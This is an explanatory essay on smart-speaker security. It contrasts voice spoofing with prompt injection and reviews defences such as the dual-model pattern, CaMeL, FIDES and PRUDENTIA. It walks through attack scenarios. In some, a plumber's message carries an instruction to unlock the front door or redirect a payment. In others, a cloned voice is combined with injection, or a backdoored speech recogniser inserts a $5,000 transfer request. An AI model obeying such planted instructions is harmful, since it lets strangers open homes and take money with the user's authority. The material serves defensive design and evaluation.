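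A household could therefore require confirmation by phone only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as a payment to someone new. Playing music and switching on lights need no confirmation. A regular payment might need only a specific spoken question, and a payment requested in the car can usually wait until the driver has parked. People who can't use a phone should have another way to confirm large payments, such as pressing a large physical button beside the speaker after it reads out the details, or a call to someone they chose in advance.

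The front door is harder, because refusing to unlock it can also do harm. If the rule requires an adult's approval by phone and both adults are in meetings, the child has to wait outside. The adults may prefer to let her unlock the door with a keypad code and have the assistant notify them, accepting a slightly higher risk that the door will open for the wrong person so that she is never locked out.

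## Whether spoofing and injection are one problem or two

A spending limit or a confirmation on the adult's phone can stop a bad payment whether it was triggered by a cloned voice or a message containing malicious instructions. Earlier checks are more specialised, with voice checks aimed at spoofing and text checks at injection. Better voice recognition therefore may not reduce a household's risk from injection, and a maker who tests for one problem may learn little about the other.

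### The argument for two problems

The argument starts from the two ideal safeguards introduced earlier, perfect speaker verification and perfect separation of instructions from content.

An injected instruction takes effect after the speaker check, once the assistant has accepted a genuine request and fetched a message needed to fulfil it. The verifier only compares the sound of the request with the enrolled voice, so its decision is the same whether or not the message contains an injected instruction. Even a perfect verifier would not prevent injection, because it would correctly find that the enrolled user made the request.

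Separation limits what the assistant may do with text or sound that its software has marked as content. It can't restrict the user's own requests, because the assistant has to act on those to be useful. A request in a cloned voice comes through the microphone and the software marks it as a request, so even perfect separation would not prevent spoofing.

Suppose the adult, or somebody playing a clone of her voice, says, "Pay the plumber what he's asking." The plumber's message gives the amount, and in two of the four cases it also contains an instruction to unlock the front door.

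| Who makes the request | What the message contains | With perfect verification only | With perfect separation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult | The amount | Pays, as she asked | Pays, as she asked |
| A clone of her voice | The amount | Refuses | Pays, though nobody in the household asked |
| The adult | The amount and the instruction | Pays and unlocks the door | Pays and leaves the door locked |
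| A clone of her voice | The amount and the instruction | Refuses | Pays and leaves the door locked |

The second and third rows matter most to the argument because in each of them one safeguard works and the other fails. In the last row, perfect verification keeps the assistant from opening the message, but the message stays in the inbox, and the door will open when the adult herself next asks about the message.

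The argument assumes that the message does not come through the microphone, and that the software decides whether a message is a request by how it arrived. Both assumptions hold for emails, web pages and text messages, but are much weaker when several voices reach one microphone.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers knew long before language models that identifying the user correctly is not enough. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates programs into code the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare had given it permission to save them in a directory that also held the company's billing records. One user gave the compiler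 the name of the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler replaced the bills with debugging output.

Nobody had impersonated anybody. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program that can be led to use its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Hardy adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence. Similarly, an assistant that misread a message did little harm until its maker connected it to a door lock.

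The confused deputy describes injection well. The assistant has the adult's authority over the door and uses it to carry out an instruction from the plumber, who has none. The term describes spoofing less well. An assistant that obeys a cloned voice uses the adult's authority for what it takes to be her request, and would be right to do so if the voice were hers, so it has not mixed up two sources of authority.

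Writers on AI agents now use Hardy's term "confused deputy" in two ways. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent manipulated through injected content: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists credential theft and replay as a separate threat, its nearest counterpart to a replayed voice. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term when a correctly identified user lacks permission for something and the agent obtains it with its own higher privileges, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries. In the household, this would happen if the child asked for a payment that the assistant can make but she can't. This second failure involves no injected text, so a maker who claims to have dealt with confused deputies may have dealt with only one of the two.

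*Silent Egress* (2026) points out a difference between injection and Hardy's case. Hardy's compiler acted for two parties, and the question was which one it was acting for at a given moment. An injected agent acts for only one party, and the uncertainty is about what that party wanted. This makes injection the harder problem, because a language model has to infer what the adult wants from input that includes the plumber's text. Hardy's programmers already knew which authority the compiler should use to write each file, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system.

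### Who speaks for whom

A second classic work, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), describes spoofing more precisely. It defines authentication as answering "Who said this?" and authorization as answering "Who is trusted to access this?" It also notes that a person can only talk to a program through a channel, such as a keyboard line or a network connection, so the program needs some reason to attribute the words to that person.

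The relation that provides this reason is *speaks for*, written $\Rightarrow$. If $A\Rightarrow B$, then whenever $A$ says something, the program may proceed as though $B$ had said it. The two failures in the kitchen come from different uses of the relation:

| Failure | What the assistant relies on | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | sound at the microphone $\Rightarrow$ adult | No |
| Injection | text message $\Rightarrow$ plumber | Yes |
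| | plumber $\Rightarrow$ adult | No |

In both cases the assistant reasons correctly from a false statement and concludes that the adult has given an order. The best reason for treating the problems as two is that the false statements depend on different facts. In spoofing, the false statement is that the sound speaks for the adult. That depends on where the sound came from, and a voice comparison is evidence about its origin. In injection, the false statement is that the plumber speaks for the adult, which depends on what she has granted. Under the *handoff* rule of Lampson and colleagues, she can make that statement true by saying so, and so can somebody who already speaks for her. The plumber cannot, and examining his voice, his number or his message will not show whether she did.

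The "speaks for" relation shows which assumption a voice clone exploits, but it does not help detect the clone. The theory works out what follows from a statement such as "this sound speaks for the adult". Evidence for that statement has to come from elsewhere, which in the kitchen example means the verifier and the spoofing countermeasure.

### One problem described twice?

A critic could accept the table above and still say that it shows a single problem. In both failures, words from a source without authority take effect with the adult's authority, because the assistant has gone wrong about their provenance. Wang and colleagues express this in a formula. Given a sound $x$ in a context $c$, the software $G$ estimates the source $\hat{s}$ and the intended addressee $\hat{d}$. A policy $P$ then decides whether to allow the operation $u$:

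$$(\hat{s},\hat{d})=G(x,c),\qquad \hat{a}=P(\hat{s},\hat{d},u,c),\qquad a^{*}=P(s^{*},d^{*},u,c)$$

The starred symbols are the true source and addressee, and the decision that would follow from them. A security failure occurs when $\hat{a}=1$ and $a^{*}=0$, meaning that the assistant allows something it would have refused if it had identified the source and addressee correctly. Wang and colleagues place spoofing, injection and confusion between users in this one chain, and say that each corrupts a different part of it.

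*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes further for text, describing injection as a way around authorization in which the attacker is the real initiator of an action taken with the user's authority. Defending against injection and enforcing authorization are, in its words, "the same problem seen from two directions". Filtering out malicious text treats a symptom if the agent's authority isn't also limited, and limiting authority deals with only part of the cause unless untrusted influence is tracked too. The paper is about agents in general, not voices, but its reasoning extends easily to a cloned voice, where the attacker also initiates an action using the adult's authority. One mechanism might then be enough for both problems. The assistant would record where every input came from, keep that record attached to the input, and check it before every action.

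The last check before an action can be the same for both problems, and limiting an assistant's authority reduces the damage in either case. But the two attacks defeat a record of where instructions came from at different points. A cloned voice produces a false record, such as "spoken in the kitchen, voice matched to the first adult". With a poisoned message, the record can be entirely correct, such as "text message from the plumber's number", and the model may still follow the instruction. Better voice recognition corrects the false record but doesn't stop the model from following the poisoned message. Strictly enforcing rules based on the record does stop that, but it would still treat the cloned voice as the first adult's. Models can also make mistakes with accurate records when nobody is attacking them, as the Gemini models did in MSI-Bench with correctly labelled transcripts.

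The formula shows why the assistant needs to know the origin of each instruction as well as the source of each sound. The same policy appears in both decisions, so they can differ only if the software has the source or the addressee wrong. Let $x$ be the adult's genuine request about the plumber's message, and let $u$ be unlocking the door. She is the source, the assistant is the addressee, and she is allowed to unlock the door. Both decisions are therefore 1, and the formula shows no failure, although she never asked for the door to be unlocked. To catch the injection, the context $c$ would have to include the fact that the idea of unlocking the door came from the message, and the policy would have to use that fact. Wang and colleagues call for something similar in their discussion of defences, saying that information about the source must stay with the content as it becomes context and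 then a request for action.

### A stranger's voice in the same sound

The critic's best evidence comes from shared audio. If an actor on television says "unlock the front door" while the adult is making a request, he is both the wrong speaker and a source of untrusted content. Verifying the speaker of every word would keep the actor's words from triggering any action reserved for enrolled people, so the claim that perfect verification leaves injection open is false in this setting.

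Lampson and colleagues note that one channel often carries several others, as when a network connection delivers data for many programs, and that no subchannel is more trustworthy than the channel that carries it. On a network, each piece of data comes with a number that assigns it to a program. Sound is different because a microphone delivers one mixed signal with no such labels. The assistant has to work out which words belong together, and differences between voices are among its best clues.

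The defence that Liu and colleagues built on this idea stopped many of the commands spoken over the user's voice, so speaker attribution does help against injection. They chose not to use enrolled voices because enrolment is impractical for the many audio agents that serve several people or passing users, and because speaker recognition is too easy to spoof to be a reliable security boundary. Their defence therefore looks only for a second voice, and would accept a cloned voice speaking alone. The same kind of acoustic evidence can help detect both spoofing and injection, but the two tests can give different results.

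Attribution also stops helping once the plumber's words arrive in a voice message, because the assistant may identify him perfectly and still have to decide which of his instructions, if any, to follow. In an attack like AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues used to take over models by making small changes to a recording, there need be no second speaker to identify.

### Attacks that use both

An attacker can combine spoofing and injection. A household might set its assistant to accept a looser voice match for reading messages than for making payments. While the family is out, an attacker could use a mediocre voice clone to get the assistant to read a message that contains an instruction to pay. If the assistant follows that instruction without checking the voice again, the payment bypasses the stricter threshold.

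Injection can also undermine verification. If the model could enrol voices through a tool call, a poisoned message could get it to add the attacker's voice to the adult's profile. Even a verifier that never made an error would then match the attacker to that profile. In Lampson and colleagues' terms, the message would have created a false "speaks for" statement on which every later check relied.

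These combinations show that each defence depends on the other, so a maker cannot safely design them in isolation, but the two weaknesses are still separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloned voice gets through 5% of the time and an injected instruction 2% of the time, independently of each other. An attack that needs both succeeds 0.1% of the time. An attacker who tries both separately, and needs only one to work, succeeds 6.9% of the time. Perfect verification would still leave the 2% risk from injection, and perfect separation would still leave the 5% risk from cloning.

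### Voice biometrics sold as an answer to injection

Some companies that sell voice authentication present it as a defence against injection. ValidSoft's *Voice-AI Prompt Injection Is Your Enterprise’s Hidden Risk* (2025) recommends that businesses whose phone systems use AI authenticate voices continuously and detect cloned and replayed speech. It argues, correctly, that security tools that read only a transcript lack the evidence of whether a voice is real. The checks it recommends could plausibly block a command from a synthetic voice or from somebody in the background of a call.

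However, the idea that this protects against injection in general is a commercial claim, and the page gives no test results. One of its examples is a call that begins as a routine inquiry and ends with the system exposing customer data. A genuine customer could talk the agent into doing that without faking a voice. If the instruction is in an email that the agent reads during the call, the product has no sound to analyse.

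An experiment in *You Are the Trigger* shows that correctly matching a voice to a person doesn't guarantee that the person gave the instruction the assistant receives. The attacker tampers with a speech recogniser while someone is adapting it for use, so that one person's ordinary voice triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. The recogniser works more or less normally for other people. In a simulated banking environment, it added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 96.9% of the target's transcripts, and agents running on GPT-4o and several Claude models then made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

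A speaker verifier would have been right to accept the target every time, because she really was speaking. Separation would also have failed, because the added sentence reached the agent as part of the user's own request. The attack requires access to the recogniser before anyone installs it, which is much harder to get than a phone number, and the researchers found that further training on clean data removed the hidden behaviour. Spoofing and injection are two separate problems, but a household with perfect safeguards against both would still be exposed to this attack.

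### A message read aloud, an old memo and a partner's email

Some everyday situations don't fit neatly under either heading. For example, the adult might get a text, supposedly from her bank, with instructions to move £500 to a "safe" account, and read it aloud to her partner while the assistant is still listening. Neither perfect safeguard helps here, or with anything else she says to her partner during an open session.

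Lampson and colleagues write $A\,|\,B$ says $s$ to mean that $A$ quotes $B$ as saying $s$, and they add that $B$ may never have said it, since $A$ could be mistaken or lying. Here the assistant should record the adult as quoting a text message, and it would be a mistake to record the order as hers. A voice match cannot prevent that mistake, because her voice is the same whether or not she is quoting, so the assistant has to rely on her wording, her intonation and the conversation so far.

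If she then says, "All right, do that," the order is hers. She has fallen for a fraud, but nobody has spoofed her voice or injected anything. The assistant may still help her by reading back the payee and the amount, as long as an attacker cannot use her "yes" to approve something else, as SafeBreach did in its attack on Gemini.

An old recording raises a different difficulty. In March the adult recorded a memo, "Pay the plumber eighty pounds," and in October she plays it in the kitchen to check what she owed him. The memo is an instruction in her own voice, and she has every right to instruct the assistant, but she is not instructing it now. Separation therefore has to depend on what the material is for in the present conversation as well as on who wrote or recorded it.

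A replay detector would reject the memo as a command, and it should, because a thief playing the same file would sound identical. The defence against spoofing therefore also prevents a mistake that involves no impostor. Lampson and colleagues treat timeliness informally, outside their formal theory, by giving the statements behind an authentication a limited lifetime. They mention that the theory could be extended with statements of the form "$s$ until $t$". The memo would need an expiry date of this kind, which recordings rarely have.

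Finally, suppose the adult's partner emails her, "Can you send the school £200 for the trip?" The mail software has confirmed that the email came from his account, and he is allowed to use the assistant to make his own payments. When she asks the assistant to read her email, it should still not pay the school, because he was asking her, not the assistant, and he has no authority over her bank account.

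Lampson and colleagues allow a limited version of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. The adult could decide that her partner's emails speak for her about the shopping list and nothing else. The assistant would then need to check that an email really came from him, because a forged one could change the list. Without her decision, his emails would have no authority to instruct the assistant, even if it could verify the sender perfectly. The assistant would ignore her decision if it treated every email as mere content, and it would pay the school without asking her if it obeyed every verified member of the family. Even an authorised email may contain text he has forwarded from somebody else, which her permission does not cover.

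### Where the surveys stand on separate mechanisms

Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 support the distinction, though neither argues for keeping the defences separate. Wang and colleagues report that researchers largely treat spoofing, how to pick out the intended speaker, and indirect injection as separate problems, and that current defences use separate mechanisms for them. They agree that an authentic voice does not give an instruction authority, but they describe the separation mainly as a gap. Few systems connect the source of a sound with its addressee, the user's authority and the permission for the action, and the checks that existing agents run before acting rarely take account of who spoke.

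Xu and colleagues similarly treat recognising a voice as evidence of who spoke, not as authorisation to act. They want separate policies and audit records for authorisation, memory writes and tool calls. But they call proposing, authorising, executing and verifying an action "logical responsibilities, not necessarily separate software modules", and accept that one model may handle several of them if the steps and the evidence remain open to inspection. This qualification is about the stages of an action, but it applies to spoofing and injection too.

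The argument for two problems shows that an assistant needs different evidence to judge whether the voice is genuine and whether the words should count as instructions. A single audio-language model could in principle make both judgements, and a voice comparison could contribute to both. But a good result on one is not evidence about the other, so a maker would have to test injection with genuine speakers and spoofing with harmless messages, and then test the two together, as in the last row of the household table. Wang and colleagues find little joint testing of this kind. Xu and colleagues add that no available evaluation of spoken interaction combines refused, outdated, ambiguous and withdrawn permissions while counting both unsafe actions and correct refusals.

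## Designs that keep identity and content apart

Judging who is speaking and judging where an instruction came from require different evidence, but ordinary software can enforce both judgements just before a tool call. The software's rules hold even if an injection has taken over the model, and Shi and colleagues warn that training alone cannot rule out such a takeover. Several designs published since 2023 therefore assume that any model that reads a stranger's text may follow instructions in it, and they limit what such a model can do.

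### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A conventional program, the *controller*, fetches and stores data and carries out the tool calls.

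1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls for the plumber's latest message.
3. The controller fetches the message, stores the text as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
4. The privileged model calls for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
6. The privileged model tells the controller to read VAR2 aloud, and the controller fills in the words.

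If the message contains an instruction to unlock the door, the quarantined model may well try to obey, but only the privileged model has access to the lock, and that model never receives the instruction. Willison allows one exception, for tasks where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "appointment" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

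Willison calls his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can still write something persuasive for the user to read or hear.

### A program that remembers where each value came from

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a further weakness. Suppose the adult says, "Pay the plumber eighty pounds. His bank details are in his message." The privileged model correctly plans a payment and leaves the quarantined model to find the account number. Text planted in the message can make the quarantined model return a thief's account number instead, so the money goes to the thief even though the plan is the one the adult wanted.

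Their system, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking the account number as well as protecting the plan. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In the plumber example, one line would fetch the message, another would have the quarantined model extract the account number in a fixed format, and a third would make the payment. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it.

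Because the account number came from the message, it counts as untrusted too. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a policy written in advance. If the account is already on the adult's list of payees, the payment can go ahead. Otherwise, the interpreter asks her.

CaMeL could also improve privacy. Extracting a number is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run at home. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the adult's request but not her messages.

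In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. It also says that prompt injection is still not fully solved, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, has trouble with such policies himself and doubts that ordinary users can manage them. A household would need good default settings from the maker.

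### Labels on every piece of data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. *Information-flow control* is an older technique from computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). A *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. Data made from two sources takes the stricter label of each kind:

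$$\ell(z)=\ell(x)\sqcup\ell(y),\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad \{A,B,C\}\sqcup\{A\}=\{A\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the label, $z$ is data made from $x$ and $y$, and $\sqcup$ combines two labels. Suppose both adults and the child ($A$, $B$ and $C$) may read the family calendar, but only the first adult ($A$) may read the plumber's message. Only $A$ may then read an answer that draws on both, and that answer is untrusted because part of it comes from the plumber.

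FIDES labels the user's request as trusted and labels each tool's results as they arrive. If a result is less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, the software hides it in a variable, as in Willison's pattern. The planner can then pass the variable on unread, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening the variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, which restricts what the planner may do afterwards. Before every tool call, a policy check compares the labels with the rules for that tool and blocks the call if the labels violate the rules.

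The rules can set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For sending a message, Costa and colleagues suggest that the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, while the text may come from an untrusted web page. FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. If the isolated model may reply only "yes" or "no" to "Does this message ask for a payment?", an attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

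The confidentiality rule is harder to apply to a kitchen speaker. FIDES sends data only if every recipient is allowed to read it, and everyone in the room can hear a loudspeaker. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that a maker can check answers too. A shared speaker would need that extra check and a way to tell who is present.

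FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the choice of action. If the adult tells the assistant to switch on the porch light when her test results are bad, a neighbour who knows about the arrangement can learn the result from the light.

### The price in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent and with a simpler system that can pass variables on but cannot open or query them. The percentages are the share of tasks each system completed when not under attack.

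| System | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Variables only | 0 | 48% | 43% | 57% | 38% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even without FIDES's variables, and the variables let the system complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. The reported zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues removed these after inspecting the cases. Across all the systems, they excluded attempts that the checks had in fact blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text.

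Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. About 24 points of this 34-point gap arose before any policy check, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. A better model should therefore recover many of the lost tasks. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

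Other tasks fail because they require what the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as *data dependent*, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of the office tasks. A household that mostly wants summaries and reminders would lose little under this policy, but one that wants the assistant to deal with its bills would lose more.

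### Fewer approvals

The comparison above may be unfair to FIDES, because the ordinary agent acted without supervision, and few people would let an undefended agent move money that way. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval for all others. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts both the tasks an agent completes and the approvals it needs.

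The agent PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the policies and may open a variable unnecessarily, and the software then blocks its next steps. PRUDENTIA gives the model the policies that apply to each tool and requires it to justify opening a variable. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of content, which changes the content's label from untrusted to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

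With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks with an average total of 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% but needed 36.8. With o3-mini and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action 24.3%.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for approval. It completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent and took about the same number of steps. But the user's tasks on WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which requires the agent to act on what it reads.

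Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs of this kind lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% and used more tokens. The extra tokens require more computing and would probably make a voice assistant take longer to answer.

Endorsement would be risky in a kitchen, because if the adult endorses the plumber's message after hearing a summary, she also endorses any sentence the summary left out. The assistant should offer endorsement only for text it has read out in full, which limits endorsement to short messages.

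### Six patterns for narrower assistants

An assistant with a limited job can do without some of this machinery. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They describe six patterns for narrower agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

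| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through retrieved content |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The details of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map and reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software combines | The answer about the attacker's own document |
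| Dual model | The privileged and quarantined models of Willison's pattern | The text and values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model composes its answer | The initial choice of action or query |

An action selector would suit a speaker that only controls lights and timers. This design can't support reading messages, because their text would have to return to the model, which the design prevents. Planning tool calls in advance allows more, but the planned tools must be harmless in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that may only find and move files. An injection could still make it find a private file and move it to a public folder.

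One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an assistant for email and calendars that users can operate by voice from a phone or watch. It seldom needs to take new instructions from the messages it reads, so they expect a fixed plan or a dual model to reduce its usefulness only slightly. They are less confident about having the user review each action, which is easy on a desktop screen but could be much harder by voice. An attacker might also hide stolen data in an outgoing email as characters that don't print, which a spoken confirmation could not reveal either.

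### Adding the speaker to the rule

FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA all treat the user as trusted, but that assumption is not safe for a shared smart speaker. They would label a false order in a cloned voice as trusted and carry it out without breaking their own security rules.

The following voice design combines ideas from these sources, none of which proposes or tests it as a whole. It labels each request with a level of *speaker assurance*, meaning how good the evidence is that a particular person made the request. It also labels each piece of data with its provenance, as in FIDES. The two kinds of label fit together easily because the framework of Costa and colleagues accepts any set of labels that software can rank and combine, and it allows labels other than "trusted" on user messages.

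The household might use four levels of assurance, each also covering everything allowed at lower levels:

| Level | Evidence about the speaker | What this level allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or a failed check | Music, timers and the kitchen light |
| 1 | The voice matches an enrolled person | That person's playlists and shopping list |
| 2 | The voice matches and a spoofing countermeasure accepts it as live | That person's messages, and the front door |
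| 3 | The person has approved the action on their unlocked phone | Payments |

If several people contribute to one request, it gets the lowest level among them. If a guest added "make it a hundred" to the adult's request, the request would drop to level 0.

Let $u$ be an action that the model proposes and $p$ the person to whom the software attributes the request. A fixed policy outside the model then applies this rule:

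$$\text{allow}(u)\iff \text{perm}(p,u)\;\wedge\;q\ge r(u)\;\wedge\;\big[(\ell_{\text{act}}=T\,\wedge\,\ell_{\text{target}}=T)\;\vee\;C(p,u)\big]$$

The *permission condition*, $\text{perm}(p,u)$, holds if the household lets person $p$ do $u$. The *assurance condition* holds if $q$, the assurance level, is at least $r(u)$, the level the action requires. An approval on the phone raises $q$ to 3, but only for the action shown on the screen.

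The *content condition*, in square brackets, depends on what determined the action. The label $\ell_{\text{act}}$ applies to the choice of action, and $\ell_{\text{target}}$ applies to the details the household wants to protect, which are the payee and amount for a payment and the door for a lock. If untrusted content influenced either label, the action needs $C(p,u)$, which means that the same person must confirm exactly this action, in words that trusted software has written. The answer must also reach the level $r(u)$, so that a clone cannot confirm its own request.

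### "Read my last message and pay what it asks"

Suppose the adult makes this request herself, and the message is the plumber's bill for eighty pounds. Her voice passes both checks, which gives level 2. She asked for this specific message to be read, so the assistant reads it aloud.

She also chose to make a payment, but she did not name the payee or the amount. The amount comes from the plumber's text. The payee depends on who wrote last, which an outsider can influence by sending a message at the right moment. Both details are therefore untrusted. The payment software looks up the sender in the family's contacts and shows "Pay Northside Plumbing £80 from the joint account?" on her phone. Her approval raises the assurance to level 3 and satisfies the content condition, so the payment goes through.

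The table shows the same request in four situations, assuming that the voice checks recognise the clone. In two of them, the message also contains an instruction to unlock the front door.

| Who speaks | What the message contains | Reading it aloud | Payment | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult | The bill | Allowed | Allowed after she approves it on her phone | Not proposed |
| A clone of her voice | The bill | Stopped by the assurance condition | Stopped by the assurance condition | Not proposed |
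| The adult | The bill and the instruction | Allowed | Allowed after she approves it on her phone | Stopped by the content condition |
| A clone of her voice | The bill and the instruction | Stopped by the assurance condition | Stopped by the assurance condition | Not proposed, because the message stays unopened |

When the adult speaks and the message contains the extra instruction, only the content condition stops the door from opening, because she has permission to unlock it and her voice has reached the required level. With separate planning and reading models, the planner would never receive the instruction, so the policy check is a second barrier in case the separation fails.

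The software should refuse to unlock the door rather than ask the adult about it, because nothing in her request involved a door. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner, which can continue with the rest of the task. With its checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of AgentDojo's tasks both with and without attacks, so software can block an injected action and still complete the user's own request.

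The voice checks will sometimes fail. In the earlier kitchen example, 16% of good clones passed them. A clone that passed would reach level 2 and get the message read aloud, which is a breach of privacy. The payment would still need approval on the adult's phone, so the assurance condition would stop it unless she approved a request she hadn't made. If the message also contained the instruction about the door, the content condition would block that instruction.

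However, a clone at level 2 could say, "Unlock the front door," and the rule would allow it, because the adult has permission and no untrusted content is involved. A household worried about this would have to require level 3 for the door and find another way to let the child in.

An injected message could also change the payment without adding an action, for instance by giving new bank details. The new account would be an untrusted target, and the rule ensures that the phone would show the payee to the adult. She would still have to notice that the payee is unfamiliar.

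### Tasks that depend on the message

If the adult says, "Do whatever the school's letter asks," she wants the letter's contents to determine what the assistant does. The content condition allows this only if she confirms each action. Someone who asks the assistant to deal with a letter probably wants to avoid reading it, so having to confirm each action removes much of the benefit.

The assistant could handle some of these requests with a short list of permitted responses. An isolated model might choose between "add a date to the calendar", "draft a reply" and "nothing", and the planner would receive only that choice. A malicious letter could then add a false date to the calendar but could not start a payment. The adult could also give the school standing authority over the calendar and nothing else. Both solutions require somebody to foresee which requests letters will contain.

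A strict information-flow policy can also allow a poor decision, because it restricts what can influence an action but does not ensure that the model judges well. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, without opening the hidden description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because only trusted data had influenced the decision.

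### False summaries and wrong labels

If the adult's sister sends a message asking to be picked up at six, an injected line could make the quarantined model report that she has cancelled. The assistant calls only the tool that reads messages, so the rule would not block anything, and the adult would not go to the station to pick her up. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack and mention an email that instructs the model to write an empty summary.

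The assistant can limit the damage by reading short messages word for word and by using a different voice for other people's text. Neither measure would make a summary reliable, so the adult should hear or read the original of anything important.

The rule also depends on correct labels. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This suits a controlled experiment, but the maker of a real assistant has no complete list of the places where attackers might write. A contact's name, a song title or the name of a neighbour's wireless network may contain a stranger's words.

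Labels can also disappear when the assistant summarises old conversations into notes about the user, so something the plumber said can be recorded as the adult's preference. Wang and colleagues describe a memory system called PPMF, which keeps a record of where information came from outside the notes and checks that record before risky tool calls. They also warn that an assistant may switch between a model in the home and one on a server when the connection fails, and that the two may apply different policies. Speaker assurance and provenance labels would have to be preserved across each switch.

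Mislabeling the speaker has the same effect. If the software attributes a line from a film to the adult, the rule treats that line as her instruction.

### What approvals can be expected to catch

In testing PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve the right actions and stop the malicious ones. They state this assumption and leave the design of the approval screen to future work. The assumption is reasonable for comparing systems, but the result of "no successful attacks" depends partly on a user who never makes a mistake.

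Asking users fewer questions should help, since Willison expects overburdened users to approve unsafe actions, as do Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In the voice design, the content condition determines when the assistant asks, so an attacker cannot prevent the question by persuading the model. An attacker can still trigger extra questions by sending messages that lead to payments, in the hope that a tired adult approves one.

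### When the request and the recording share a microphone

Applying the rule requires separating the request from the content. This is simple for a voice message that arrives as a file, because the controller can give the whole file to a quarantined audio-language model without tools and send the adult's spoken request to the planner. An attack like AudioHijack might still corrupt the answer about the file but could not call a tool directly. None of the sources tested this arrangement with sound, but it follows the same logic as the designs for text.

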